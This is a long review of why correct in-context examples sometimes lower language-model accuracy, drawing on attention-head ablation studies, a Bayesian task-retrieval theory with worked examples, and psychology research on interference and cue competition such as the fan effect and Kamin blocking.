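The largest gap is that the study reports no accuracy for the prompts with random text. It therefore cannot show how much of any gain or loss in accuracy was due to length. (The paper also says that leaving out Granite, an outlier, weakens the correlation from 0.65 to 0.50. Recalculating it from the published table gives about 0.86, so the result doesn't depend on that model.)

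### Blocking a model's view of the examples

Ovcharov tested whether the examples caused Llama's drop in accuracy on news by blocking attention to them from the prompt's final token, where the model produces its answer. The examples stayed in the prompt, so its length didn't change. Accuracy rose from 55.9% to 59.3%, slightly above the 58.3% Llama scored without examples. The paper concludes that the content of the examples harms this model.

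The gain is 7 of 204 texts, and the result is only 2 texts better than with no examples. The paper doesn't report how many answers changed in each direction, so the gain could be noise.

The block also left an indirect route from the examples to the final token, because the news text comes after the examples and its tokens could still carry information from them. The test therefore doesn't show how Llama would do with no influence from the examples. It also covers only one model, compressed to 4 bits per weight, and the compression may itself affect how the model handles examples.

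### Heads that copy and heads that summarise the task

Blocking can also target individual parts of a model, such as attention heads. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight and passes on information from the tokens with the most weight. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads.

An induction head continues repeated patterns. When the current token has appeared before, the head gives most weight to the token that followed it last time. In the shop's three-shot prompt, the final "Department:" matches the three earlier ones, so an induction head passes on information from the answers after them, "billing" and "delivery". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) was an influential early study of these heads.

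A function vector is a compact summary of the task. Other attention heads carry it from the examples to the point where the model answers. Researchers can extract the vector from one prompt and insert it into another. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), inserting a closely related kind of vector into prompts without examples raised translation accuracy from 8.6% to 62.1%.

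Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. They disabled heads by replacing their output with its average over many prompts, then measured accuracy with ten examples. Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy far more than disabling induction heads. In models with over a billion parameters, disabling induction heads had little more effect than disabling random heads, as long as the strongest function-vector heads stayed active. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) also found greater losses from disabling function-vector heads in three other models.

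Induction heads may mainly help a model recognise which answers are permitted. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) found that induction heads overlap much more with heads that promote the whole set of labels than with heads that pick out the correct one. This could explain why a model that copies from examples gives a permitted but wrong answer.

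### Does disabling these heads reduce the harm?

The experiments above measure how much of the benefit disappears when a head is disabled. Showing that a head causes harm would require finding that accuracy rises when it is disabled.

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found such an effect for wrong labels. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they identified five attention heads that copied labels from earlier examples of the same class. Disabling these heads, about 1% of the total, reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and wrong labels by 38.9% on average over 14 datasets, and lowered accuracy with correct labels only slightly. Copying therefore caused a substantial part of the harm from wrong labels, but the result doesn't explain why correct examples would hurt.

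Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B correct examples of a task in which it had to label letter strings "Foo" if they followed a pattern, such as XHXH, and "Bar" if they did not, such as ZEWF. With ten examples in the prompt, disabling three induction heads lowered the model's accuracy on patterned strings by about 75 percentage points and raised its accuracy on unpatterned strings. The increase could simply mean that the model answered "Bar" more often, which would help on unpatterned strings whether or not it could tell the two kinds apart.

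*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence, tracing how three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters sort sentences into two classes with invented labels such as "foo" and "bar". About 90 "reader" heads give weight to the labels of examples in the same class as the query. Gao and Gao describe them as induction heads that match on class instead of on identical tokens. Another two dozen heads, which they call brakes, work against whichever label came last.

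In Qwen3-4B, disabling 20 readers roughly halved the odds of the correct label over the wrong one. Disabling the 24 brakes raised those odds about fourfold, so some heads do weaken the effect of correct examples. But the brakes are also useful, because without them the model favoured the most recent label. The experiment measured odds rather than accuracy, and more examples generally helped on this task. The model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class and 96% with six.

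Gao and Gao also found that the readers divide a nearly fixed amount of attention among the matching examples. One head gave them 18% of its attention when there were six and 19% when there were nine, so the attention per example fell by about 30%. This resembles cue overload, in which a reminder weakens as more items are linked to it. The dilution does little harm here because all the matching examples have the same label. In mathematics, where each example has a different solution, it could weaken the influence of the most useful example, but none of these studies tested that.

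Function vectors may dilute in a similar way. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, extracted a vector vᵢ from each example in a prompt and found that the vector for the whole prompt was close to a weighted sum:

v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

In ordinary prompts, later examples had more weight. When some examples fitted more than one task, the heads gave more attention to the unambiguous ones. For instance, turning "NATO" into "NATO" fits both "write in capitals" and "copy the word", while turning "cat" into "CAT" fits only the capitals rule. This weighting gives a model some protection against uninformative examples, though the study did not test whether adding such examples lowers accuracy.

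None of these head experiments starts from a case in which adding correct examples clearly lowers accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B's 9-point drop on HellaSwag between 128 and 1,024 examples would be a good case to test. Researchers could disable induction heads, function-vector heads and random heads in turn, and measure accuracy at both lengths. If disabling induction heads raised the score at 1,024 examples but not at 128, and disabling random heads had no such effect, copying would be a likely cause of the decline.

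## A mathematical model in which examples first hurt and then help

Experiments on attention heads can show which parts of a language model use the examples, but not why using correct examples would ever make an answer worse. To study why, theorists define an ideal learner that makes the best possible use of every example, and calculate how its error changes as it sees more of them. They find that even this learner's error can rise before it falls.

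### Working out which task the prompt contains

A language model's training text includes many kinds of task, such as translations, quizzes and lists of sums. A model that can tell these apart will predict the next word better. On this view, in-context learning is a form of inference in which the model uses the examples as evidence about which task the user means.

Bayes' rule gives the size of each update. Suppose a prompt is equally likely to be a translation exercise or a quiz, and its first example is three times as likely to occur in a quiz as in a translation exercise. The odds of a quiz are then 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A second example of the same kind makes the odds 9 to 1, and a fourth makes them 81 to 1. Because each example multiplies the odds, a few can make the learner almost certain of a task, even if it is the wrong one.

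Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, show how a correct example might lead to a wrong answer. They gave GPT-3.5 the question "What is the color of apple?" with its Korean translation, followed by "What is the color of banana?" The right response was a Korean translation of the second question, but GPT-3.5 wrote, in Korean, that bananas are yellow. The example's input was a question, and in most text a question is followed by an answer. This is only one case, and the prompt had no instruction to translate.

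### Groups of tasks with typical inputs

To study the effect mathematically, Lin and Lee use very simple tasks. The input is a number x, and the correct answer is w × x, where the slope w defines the task. (Their full version uses lists of numbers, but a single number is enough to show how it works.) Tasks come in groups, and each group has its own typical slope and its own typical inputs. Each training sequence arises in three steps:

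1. Pick a group at random.
2. Pick a task from that group, with a slope and an average input close to the group's typical values.
3. Generate inputs around that average, and answers close to w × x.

The learner sees only the inputs and answers, never the group or the slope. The ideal learner is the one with the smallest average squared error over all such sequences. Its answer to a new input x is

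answer = x × (p₁ŵ₁ + p₂ŵ₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the probability it gives to group 1 after reading the prompt, and ŵ₁ is its best estimate of the slope if group 1 is the right one.

Examples change this answer by shifting the probabilities of the groups, which amounts to choosing a group, and by adjusting the slope estimates within each group. Lin and Lee call the process task retrieval when the first effect dominates and task learning when the second does. Examples select a group quickly because their evidence multiplies, but they adjust the slope estimates slowly if the tasks in a group are nearly alike, because slopes far from the typical one are then unlikely.

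Lin and Lee also trained a ten-layer transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on sequences like these. Its predictions came close to the ideal ones, but less so with more groups or longer inputs.

### A worked example

Suppose the true slope is +1, and there are two groups, equally likely before any examples, with typical slopes of +1 and −1. The inputs in the prompt are typical of the −1 group, so each example triples the odds of that group even though the example's answer is correct. After k examples, the probability of the wrong group is 3ᵏ/(3ᵏ + 1).

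The learner also adjusts its estimates. For the wrong group, the estimated slope after k examples is

(−1 + 0.05k)/(1 + 0.05k)

This starts at −1 and slowly approaches +1. For the right group, the estimate is +1 throughout. The learner's overall slope is the average of the two estimates, weighted by the probabilities:

| Examples | Probability of wrong group | Wrong group's estimate | Overall slope | Squared error |
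|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 75% | −0.90 | −0.43 | 2.04 |
| 4 | 99% | −0.67 | −0.65 | 2.71 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

The error peaks at 2.81 after three examples, and the learner needs more than 20 to do better than it did with none. The overall slope is 0 at the start because the learner gives equal weight to two opposite slopes. It is 0 again after 20 examples because the learner puts almost all its weight on the wrong group, whose estimate has moved halfway to the true value.

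The learner recovers only by adjusting the wrong group's estimate until it is nearly correct, and it never identifies which group has the right slope.

The mechanism that causes the early rise also makes a few examples so useful on ordinary tasks. If each example favoured the right group by 3 to 1, the error would fall from 1.00 to 0.23 after one example. The ideal learner can't do worse with an extra example when averaged over all its training tasks, because it could always ignore the example. The error rises here because this task is unusual in combining the inputs of one group with the slope of the other.

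The example simplifies Lin and Lee's own one-number case in several ways:

- In their case, each example favours the wrong group by about 2.7 to 1 on average, not by exactly 3 to 1. The input favours the wrong group by about 7.4 to 1, and the answer favours the right group by about 2.7 to 1. The input counts for more because the learner expects answers to be noisy.
- The input of the query is also evidence. In their case, it favours the wrong group by about 7 to 1 before the learner has seen any examples.
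- Their learner adjusts about 40 times more slowly. In their calculations, choosing a group dominated up to about 32 examples.
- The table gives the squared error of the slope. The squared error of an answer is this number multiplied by x².

### When the early rise must happen

Lin and Lee prove that the error must rise under certain conditions. They first identify the most misleading group, which is the one that fits the prompt best. With one number as input, the misfit of group m is

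misfit = (μₘ − μ*)²/(2σₓ²) + (wₘ − w*)²(μ*² + τ²)/(2σᵧ²)

In this formula, μₘ and wₘ are the group's typical input and slope, while μ* and w* are the prompt's real average input and slope. The learner expects noise of σₓ in the inputs and σᵧ in the answers, and τ is the actual spread of the inputs. The first term measures how unusual the inputs are for the group, and the second measures how far off the group's answers would be. In the one-number case, the wrong group has a misfit of 1 and the right group a misfit of 2, so the examples lead the learner toward the wrong group.

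The theorem is that, for some number of examples, the average error is higher than with none if two conditions hold. First, relying entirely on the most misleading group must give a larger error than the learner makes with no examples. Second, tasks within a group must vary little enough relative to the noise in individual inputs and answers.

The proof depends on the learner settling on a group long before it adjusts the slope, which happens when tasks within a group are nearly identical. At some point the learner therefore relies almost entirely on the misleading group, and by the first condition, this is worse than having no examples.

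The theorem doesn't give the size of the rise in error or the number of examples at which it occurs. The later fall follows from a separate result, an upper limit on the error that shrinks with the square of the number of examples. Lin and Lee acknowledge that real language tasks are far from linear and that their proofs assume examples without errors. They also found an early rise with noisy answers, curved functions and sequences of symbols, but they designed the last two tasks to produce one. These results show that the effect can occur in more settings, but they don't show that it is common.

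### One example on LAMBADA

The main real-world result that Lin and Lee set out to explain is GPT-3's accuracy on LAMBADA, which fell from 76.2% with no examples to 72.5% with one, then rose to 86.4% with several. In their account, a single example could make the model retrieve the wrong skill, and further examples correct this.

The scores fall and then rise, as the model predicts, but the comparison is flawed because only the prompts with examples used the fill-in-the-blank format. Brown and colleagues found that this format with one example did worse than the zero-shot prompt for every size of GPT-3. They didn't report a score for the format without examples. If GPT-3 would have scored below its one-example score of 72.5% on that prompt, then the example helped and the change of format caused the drop.

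LAMBADA scores are sensitive to the prompt format and the dataset version. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reports that GPT-3's fill-in-the-blank format raised the accuracy of T0, an early instruction-trained model, to 27.8%. Using GPT-3's version of the dataset as well raised it to 40.5%.

The same paper notes that an estimated 57% of the test passages were in GPT-3's training data. Memorizing them would probably help most with the zero-shot prompt, which left the passages unaltered. However, Brown and colleagues concluded from their own analysis that the overlap had a negligible effect.

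A clear dip after one example was rare in GPT-3's results. HellaSwag showed a much smaller dip than LAMBADA, with scores of 78.9% with no examples, 78.1% with one, and 79.3% with more. One example improved translation in all six directions tested. The rarity of these dips is compatible with the theory, which predicts a rise in error only when the inputs suggest the wrong task, but it leaves LAMBADA as the only clear case, and a doubtful one.

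Researchers could test this more directly by building on the banana question. They could give a model many translation prompts in which every sentence is a question, and count how often it answers instead of translating. If the theory is right, such answers should become more common after the first example and then disappear as examples accumulate. They should be rare throughout if the sentences to translate are ordinary statements.

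### Wrong labels that help before they hurt

The theory also predicts the reverse pattern, which Lin and Lee call bounded efficacy, when the examples have wrong answers and the user wants the right ones. The first few examples should help, because their inputs and roughly correct answers identify the group, but later ones should hurt, because the learner starts to adjust to the errors.

They tested it on GPT-4 with sums of two-digit numbers. Each example gave a result that was one too high, such as 59(?)22=82, and the symbol "(?)" hid the operation. The table, calculated from their error rates, gives the share of answers that matched each rule:

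| Examples | Ordinary sum | Sum plus one | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.0% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 63.8% | 1.7% | 34.5% |
| 2 | 66.1% | 4.1% | 29.8% |
| 4 | 50.7% | 39.5% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 20.7% | 75.6% | 3.7% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 83.2% | 1.9% |

GPT-4 mostly treated the task as ordinary addition when given one or two examples, and mostly followed the altered rule when given eight or more, as the theory predicts. Part of the early gain is trivial, because without examples the prompt gave no way to tell what "(?)" meant. Three of the four zero-shot replies that Lin and Lee print were requests for more information.

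Whether the later examples did harm depends on which rule is used to score the answers. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 66.1% to 14.9% when scored by ordinary addition, but rose from 4.1% to 83.2% when scored by the rule the examples followed. GPT-4 didn't lose its ability to add, just as DeepSeek's R1 could still recognise a positive film review when it followed reversed labels.

Lin and Lee suspected that Min and colleagues had found little harm from random labels only because the tests stopped at 32 examples. They repeated the experiment with longer prompts on five classification datasets, using GPT-4 and four open models from the Mistral and Llama 2 families. With random labels, errors began to increase after far fewer examples than with correct labels. The two kinds of prompt are about equally long, so length doesn't explain the difference.

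### The same patterns in a different task

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, found both patterns in small transformers trained on quite different data. The training sequences came from a fixed set of Markov chains, which generate random sequences where the next symbol depends only on the current one. A transformer can continue a new sequence by looking for similar chains from its training or by estimating the probabilities from the sequence itself. These methods correspond roughly to choosing a group and adjusting within it.

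The early rise in error appeared in transformers that had trained for long enough on 32 chains. They relied on training chains similar to the sequence when it was short, and more on the sequence itself when it was long. With far fewer or far more chains, or less training, they could rely mainly on other strategies. Park and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to make claims about in-context learning that hold in all settings. Whether a particular language model gets worse after one example may therefore depend on details of its training that outsiders don't know.

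### Adding an instruction

Lin and Lee's ideal learner receives no instruction, but most prompts today contain one. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) extends the Bayesian approach to prompts with a written description of the task. In its simplest case, the task consists of d unknown numbers, and the description is certain to apply and removes a share s of the uncertainty about them. Such a description is worth at least s × d examples, because n examples can determine at most n of the d numbers. If a task has 100 unknown numbers and the description removes half of the uncertainty, matching it takes at least 50 examples.

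In the more general case, the learner isn't sure that the description applies. Examples then change both its estimate of the task and its confidence in the description. Correct but unrepresentative examples could therefore do harm in another way, by lowering the learner's confidence in a description that is right.

This effect could be large. Suppose we change the worked example so that an instruction makes the right group 100 times as likely as the wrong one at the start, while each example still favours the wrong group by 3 to 1. The error is almost zero with no examples, 0.56 after four, and 2.01 at its peak after seven. The learner's answers go from almost perfect to very poor, even though every example is correct. The instruction delays the rise in error but doesn't prevent it.

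### A peak at one example

Some models improve with the first example and then get worse, the reverse of the LAMBADA pattern. Yin and Wang found this in small transformers trained on chains of simple sums (*Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, 2025). In one chain, B is always A + 1 and C is always B + 2. During training, the transformers saw only short pieces of a chain, mixed with unrelated letters. In the test, the models had to write out the whole chain from its first value. The examples in the test prompts were complete chains with other numbers.

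Without examples, the transformers almost never produced a correct chain. They could calculate each value but could not identify which letter came next. One complete example supplied the order, and accuracy rose sharply. With two to four examples, accuracy levelled off or fell.

Yin and Wang attribute the fall to a growing mismatch with the training data. Suppose a complete chain has eight letters but the training pieces had only three. Each example then contains five more letters of the chain than any training piece did, so one example adds five extra letters and four add 20. The first example already gives the full order, so the others increase the mismatch without adding information.

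To check this, they tested the same transformers on shorter chains. When the chains were about as long as the training pieces, accuracy didn't fall after the first example. With longer chains it did, and the drop grew with chain length. This supports their explanation, but longer chains also make the prompt longer and require more steps, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the mismatch.

A real model may handle a prompt badly if it resembles nothing in the model's training, and a list of 1,024 solved HellaSwag questions could be such a prompt. The ideal learner can't have this problem, because the theory assumes perfect training on prompts of the same general form. The transformers in this experiment were tiny, mostly with three layers, and Yin and Wang caution that their conclusions may not apply directly to real language models.

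### Late declines, order and length

Lin and Lee's theory can't explain why accuracy would fall permanently after many correct examples. Their learner's error eventually approaches zero, but Qwen2.5-72B did worse on HellaSwag with 1,024 examples than with 128.

A learner that can choose a group but not adjust within it would become less accurate and not recover. In the original worked example, its error would rise from 1.00 to 2.25 after one example and 3.90 after four, then stay close to 4. Park and colleagues likewise note that relying only on known chains works worse on new chains as the sequence gets longer. This limitation could explain why a model gets worse from the first examples, as LLaMA-3.2-3B did in the software-requirements test. It doesn't explain models that first improve for 5 to 20 examples, unless something else, such as a strong instruction, delays the harm.

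The order of the examples also doesn't affect the ideal learner's answer, which depends only on sums over all of them. But in experiments by Li and colleagues, changing the order shifted real models' results by about 2 percentage points on average.

Other evidence suggests that language models are not ideal Bayesian learners. If such a learner added examples it had generated itself to the prompt, its predictions should stay the same on average, since it would have learned nothing new. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites a study in which language models violated this requirement, known as the martingale property. The theory may still describe the effect of the first few examples reasonably well, but it can't be an exact account of the models' behavior.

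The theory does not account for prompt length. Irrelevant text would not change an ideal learner's answer because it carries no evidence about the task, but real models often lose accuracy when a prompt contains a lot of it. Repeating a worked solution lowered accuracy in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, but it would not have harmed an ideal learner that recognised the copies.

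## Human and animal experiments on interference and cue competition

Psychologists have long studied two ways in which extra material can make the answers of people or animals worse. Interference is mainly a failure to retrieve what they have learned, while cue competition is a failure to learn about one signal because another already predicts the same outcome or is easier to notice. Either could explain why a correct example might lower a model's accuracy.

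### Earlier lists and later recall

Until the 1950s, memory researchers mostly blamed forgetting on what people learned afterwards. *Buildup and release from proactive interference* (Kliegl and Bäuml, 2021) credits a 1957 paper by Underwood with showing that earlier learning also matters. Underwood wanted to explain why people forgot far more within a day in some published experiments than in others. According to Simply Psychology's *Proactive & Retroactive Interference*, he looked at how many lists of nonsense syllables the participants in each experiment had already learned. People who had learned only one list recalled 70% to 80% of it a day later, while those who had learned 20 earlier lists recalled about 20% of the newest one. This disruption of newer memories by older ones is called proactive interference.

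The experiments Underwood compared may have differed in other ways. In 1962, Keppel and Underwood found the effect within a single experiment, over seconds instead of a day. They used a task in which a person briefly sees an item, such as three consonants, does something distracting for a few seconds and then tries to recall the item. Loftus and Patterson (1975) report in *Components of Short-Term Proactive Interference* that recall after the longer delays fell from 99% on the first trial to 58% by the third.

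Earlier items don't account for all forgetting in this task. *Short Term Forgetting in the Absence of Proactive Interference* reports two experiments that tested each person only once, so there were no earlier items. People still forgot a significant amount, though less than with repeated trials.

Loftus and Patterson wanted to know whether people store the later items less well or only have trouble finding them. Across three experiments, 256 students saw sets of three words from one category, such as metals. After each set, they read random digits aloud for 15 seconds and then tried to recall the words. The category changed after every three sets. At the end, the students took an unexpected recall test on words from the whole session.

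Recalling a word is also practice, which could distort the final test. The researchers therefore skipped the first recall test on a random half of the trials, and used only the words from those trials to measure final recall:

| Test | First set in a category | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall after 15 seconds | 87.8% | 69.7% | 61.1% |
| Final recall without hints | 29.9% | 29.7% | 28.4% |
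| Final recall with category names | 42.6% | 43.6% | 38.5% |

Recall after 15 seconds fell by 27 points from the first set to the third, but final recall without hints hardly changed. The students had apparently stored the third set about as well as the first but had trouble retrieving it. Final recall with category names did fall by a small but statistically significant amount, but the decline was no longer significant when the researchers excluded words students had mistakenly produced in other trials.

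Other evidence suggests that storage plays some part. Kliegl and Bäuml describe a study in which people's pupils narrowed over successive lists, a sign of falling attention. Recall improved when the category changed, but pupil size did not recover.

### Similarity and better reminders

Interference depends on how similar the earlier items are to the new ones. After several lists of fruits, recall improves more if the next list contains professions than if it contains vegetables. A more specific reminder can also improve recall. *Tests of the generality of the cue-overload principle* (Gardiner, 1983) describes a 1972 experiment by a different Gardiner, with Craik and Birtwistle. People studied three sets of words of one kind, such as garden flowers, followed by a set of wild flowers. Those given only the general reminder "flowers" recalled the fourth set no better than the third. Those told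 that the last set contained wild flowers recalled it better, whether they were told before studying the words or just before recalling them.

The late reminder can't have changed how people stored the words, so it must have helped them during recall. Gardiner suggests that it let them tell the wild flowers apart from the earlier words.

Older material can also improve recall of newer material. In one kind of experiment, people learn a pair such as "house–rent", later learn "house–lease", and must then recall the second answer. Kliegl and Bäuml report that the first pair helps if people notice the change while studying and remember it during the test, but interferes if they miss the change or forget it.

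### Cue overload

In the 1970s, Watkins and Watkins proposed a principle they called cue overload to cover many such results. Recall depends on cues, and a cue becomes less effective as more items become attached to it. For example, each new visit to the same car park makes it harder to remember where the car is this time.

Gardiner tested the principle by changing the number of similar items. In one experiment, 16 students memorised six words from one category, such as birds. They then copied out 6 or 12 other words, from either the same category or a different one, and tried to recall the original six. Average recall was:

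| Words copied | Same category | Different category |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 61.5% | 67.7% |
| 12 | 49.5% | 65.1% |

The words from a different category serve much the same purpose as a length-matched control. Copying 12 words takes longer than copying 6 whatever their category, but only bird names should overload the cue "birds". Doubling the bird names lowered recall by 12 points, while doubling the words from the other category lowered it by less than 3.

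These results fit the principle, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The difference between the two declines wasn't statistically significant, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance in roughly one experiment in seven.

Some of the students' errors resemble those of a model that copies from its examples. When the words came from the same category, the students mistakenly wrote down a total of 26 copied words after copying 6 words and 39 after copying 12. Gardiner thought these errors were too few to explain the whole decline in recall, but they suggest that confusion between the lists contributed to it.

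A copied answer alone doesn't show interference in this sense. The model must also be able to answer correctly without the competing examples, and similar examples must reduce its accuracy more than unrelated text of the same length does.

Gardiner's main objection is that the principle can become circular, because it doesn't specify in advance which cue people will use. A researcher can always explain poor recall by saying that the cue was overloaded, and good recall by saying that people used another one. For example, recall is worse for long lists than for short ones, supposedly because long lists overload the cue "the last list". But if people used that cue in experiments with several lists, the earlier lists shouldn't interfere at all. In four further experiments, Gardiner found that the principle also failed to predict how recall depends on whether a word is a typical member of its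 category, such as "robin" for birds.

### Facts that share a concept

Interference can slow recall even when people have learned the material perfectly. *Retrieval of Information from Long-Term Memory* (Anderson, 1983) describes the standard experiment. People memorised 26 sentences such as "A lawyer is in the park", with one to three sentences about each person and each place. After practising until they could recall them all, they saw sentences on a screen and pressed a key to show whether they had studied each one. The sentences they had not studied combined the same people and places in new ways.

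People took longer to recognise a sentence when they knew more facts about the person or place in it. The average time was 1.17 seconds for places with one fact, 1.25 seconds for places with three, and 1.36 seconds when both the person and the place had three. This is the fan effect, named after the links that fan out from a concept to its facts. People made few errors and usually corrected themselves at once.

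Anderson's explanation is that reading "lawyer" activates the concept in memory, and that a limited amount of activation spreads from it to all the facts about lawyers. With three equally practised facts, each gets a third of it and takes longer to reach the level needed for recognition. (Gao and Gao's attention heads share out their attention in a similar way.)

A follow-up experiment showed that recognition speed depended more on a fact's share of the total practice than on the number of facts. Some people or places had two facts and others had four, but in both cases certain facts received half of all the practice. Participants recognised these at nearly the same speed whether there was one competing fact or three. They were slower to recognise facts with a small share of the practice, so one heavily practised competing fact may slow recognition as much as several less practised ones.

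Learning new facts can also slow people's access to what they already know, which is closer to what happens when a prompt adds examples to a model's existing knowledge. In an experiment by Lewis and Anderson, people learned invented facts about famous figures, for example that George Washington wrote *Tom Sawyer*. The more invented facts they learned about a figure, the longer they took to confirm real ones, such as that Washington crossed the Delaware.

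Experts are not the slowest to answer questions about their own subject, as they would be if this held everywhere. Anderson calls this the paradox of the expert. People took 2.16 seconds to confirm that Ted Kennedy was a senator but 2.50 seconds for the less famous Birch Bayh, although they presumably knew more about Kennedy. Practice explains part of this, since well-practised facts are faster to retrieve. How people organise facts may also matter. In *Differential fan effect and attentional focus*, Sohn, Anderson and colleagues discuss a rival theory that the fan effect disappears when people combine related facts into a single mental picture of a situation.

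### When reminders impair recall

In 1968, Slamecka reported that reminders can make recall worse. After studying a list of words, people who saw part of the list again before recall often remembered fewer of the remaining words than people who saw no reminders. *Self-paced part-list cuing* recounts that researchers first dismissed the result as a product of the procedure, but that it has since appeared in many kinds of experiments.

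In Roediger's *Inhibition in recall from cueing with recall targets*, people studied lists of words from several categories. Those who then received the category names along with some of the words recalled fewer of the remaining words than those who received only the names. Gardiner notes that words from the same categories impair recall about as much even when they weren't on the list.

Cue overload offers one explanation, because each word shown again is another item attached to the same cue. *The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing* describes three others:

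- Blocking: seeing some words again strengthens them in memory, so they keep coming to mind in place of the missing ones. (Kamin's blocking, described below, is a different effect.)
- Inhibition: people silently recall the words they see, and this weakens their memory of the others.
- Strategy disruption: people plan an order for recalling the list while they study it, and the reminders force them into a different order.

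No single explanation covers all the results. Reminders also impair performance in recognition tests, where people see a word and judge whether it was on the list. That fits inhibition, because a weaker memory should be harder to recognise. A disrupted plan is a less natural explanation, since people don't need to search for the words in any particular order. The same is true when reminders impair recall in tests where the experimenter sets the order for everyone.

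The explanations also predict different effects from removing the reminders. Recall should then improve if the reminders only disrupted a person's plan for remembering or kept coming to mind, but the harm should last longer if they weakened the other memories. An equivalent test for a language model would be to remove the examples before it answers, as Wang and colleagues did with worked solutions.

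Reminders can also help, as *Part-set cuing effects in spatial memory* notes. Gardiner describes an account by Roediger that tries to explain why reminders sometimes help and sometimes hurt recall. In this account, a reminder helps if it points to a whole category that the person would otherwise have forgotten. Once the person has thought of the category, further reminders from it only make the remaining words harder to recall.

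### Overshadowing and blocking

In cue competition, learning about one signal that predicts an outcome reduces learning about another. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* illustrates this with a squirrel looking for fallen fruit under a tree that has a distinctive shape and, in some seasons, a strong smell. In overshadowing, the squirrel always meets the shape and the smell together and learns mostly about the smell, which is easier to notice. In blocking, the squirrel first meets the tree in a season without the smell and learns to use the shape. When the smell appears later, the squirrel learns little about it because the shape already predicts the fruit.

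*Classical Conditioning* summarises the electric-shock experiments in which Kamin discovered blocking. An animal first learned that a light came before a shock. Kamin then presented the light together with a sound, followed by a shock. When the sound later came on alone, the animal didn't respond to it, even though the sound had always come before a shock. Some evidence suggests that animals notice the added sound but learn that it is redundant.

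### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

The best-known explanation of blocking is a rule that Rescorla and Wagner published in 1972. It assumes that animals learn from surprise, so a signal gains little strength when other signals already predict the outcome. On each trial, the strength V of every signal present changes by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026) explain the terms in *PALMS*, a paper presenting a program that simulates this and other models of learning. V is how strongly the signal predicts the outcome. λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, and is zero on trials without the outcome. ΣV is the combined strength of all the signals present, so λ − ΣV measures how surprising the outcome is. The speed of learning depends on α, which is higher for more noticeable signals, and β, which is higher for more intense outcomes.

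Suppose αβ is 0.3 for both the light and the sound, and λ is 1. In the first phase, the light alone precedes the shock on each of eight trials. On the first trial, nothing predicts the shock, so the light's strength rises by 0.3 × (1 − 0) = 0.30. On the second, it rises by 0.3 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.21, to 0.51. Each trial removes 30% of the remaining surprise, so after eight trials the light's strength is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 0.94.

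In the second phase, the light and the sound come on together for eight more trials. Only 0.06 of the surprise is left, and the two signals share it. A control group goes through the second phase without having learned about the light. The sound's strength develops as follows:

| Trials with light and sound | Sound, after training with the light | Sound, in the control group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
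| 2 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

Both groups had the same eight pairings of the sound with a shock, but the sound's associative strength ended at about 0.03 in one group and 0.50 in the other. More trials would barely strengthen it, because the animals already almost fully expect the shock.

The rule also predicts overshadowing. Even in the control group, the sound reached only 0.50, whereas it would have reached 0.94 in eight trials by itself. The effect on one signal is stronger when the other is more noticeable. If αβ is 0.4 for the light and 0.1 for the sound, eight trials together give the light a strength of 0.80 and the sound 0.20, whereas the sound would have reached 0.57 by itself.

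Other theories explain learning through changes in attention. Fixman and colleagues contrast Mackintosh's theory, in which animals attend most to the best available predictors, with that of Pearce and Hall, in which they attend most to signals whose consequences are uncertain. Experiments support both. In Miller's comparator hypothesis, animals learn about the added sound, and the competition arises only when they are tested. If that is right, cue competition would be a failure to use what the animal has learned, and would be harder to distinguish from interference.

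### Failures to replicate blocking

Blocking has proved less reliable than its place in textbooks suggests. Maes and colleagues reported 15 experiments that failed to find it. Seraganian (2022) recounts in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect* that Soto objected to both their reasoning and their methods. Maes and colleagues accepted some problems of interpretation, but maintained that the failures were meaningful and that researchers should study more closely when blocking occurs.

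*Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning* cites Soto's observation that many of the 15 experiments used two signals of the same kind, such as two sights. Three current theories of learning predict weak blocking or none in such cases. The paper also reports another failure to find blocking, in adults who used visual landmarks to navigate a virtual maze, and suggests that similar signals may have contributed to it.

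Seraganian argues that Maes and colleagues tested a distorted version of the effect. He questions whether their signals were noticeable and independent enough, and criticises them for using several test trials and only one control procedure. Repeated tests could matter because, under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a signal loses strength each time it appears without the outcome.

Other researchers have found blocking in people. Vogel, Glynn and Wagner (2015) found it reliably in one experiment on judging causes and saw the same pattern in a second. But the effect can be very small. In *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations*, 200 people estimated how likely various items were to cause an allergy. Their average estimate was 0.55 for items that should have been blocked and 0.61 for comparison items, a difference of 0.15 standard deviations.

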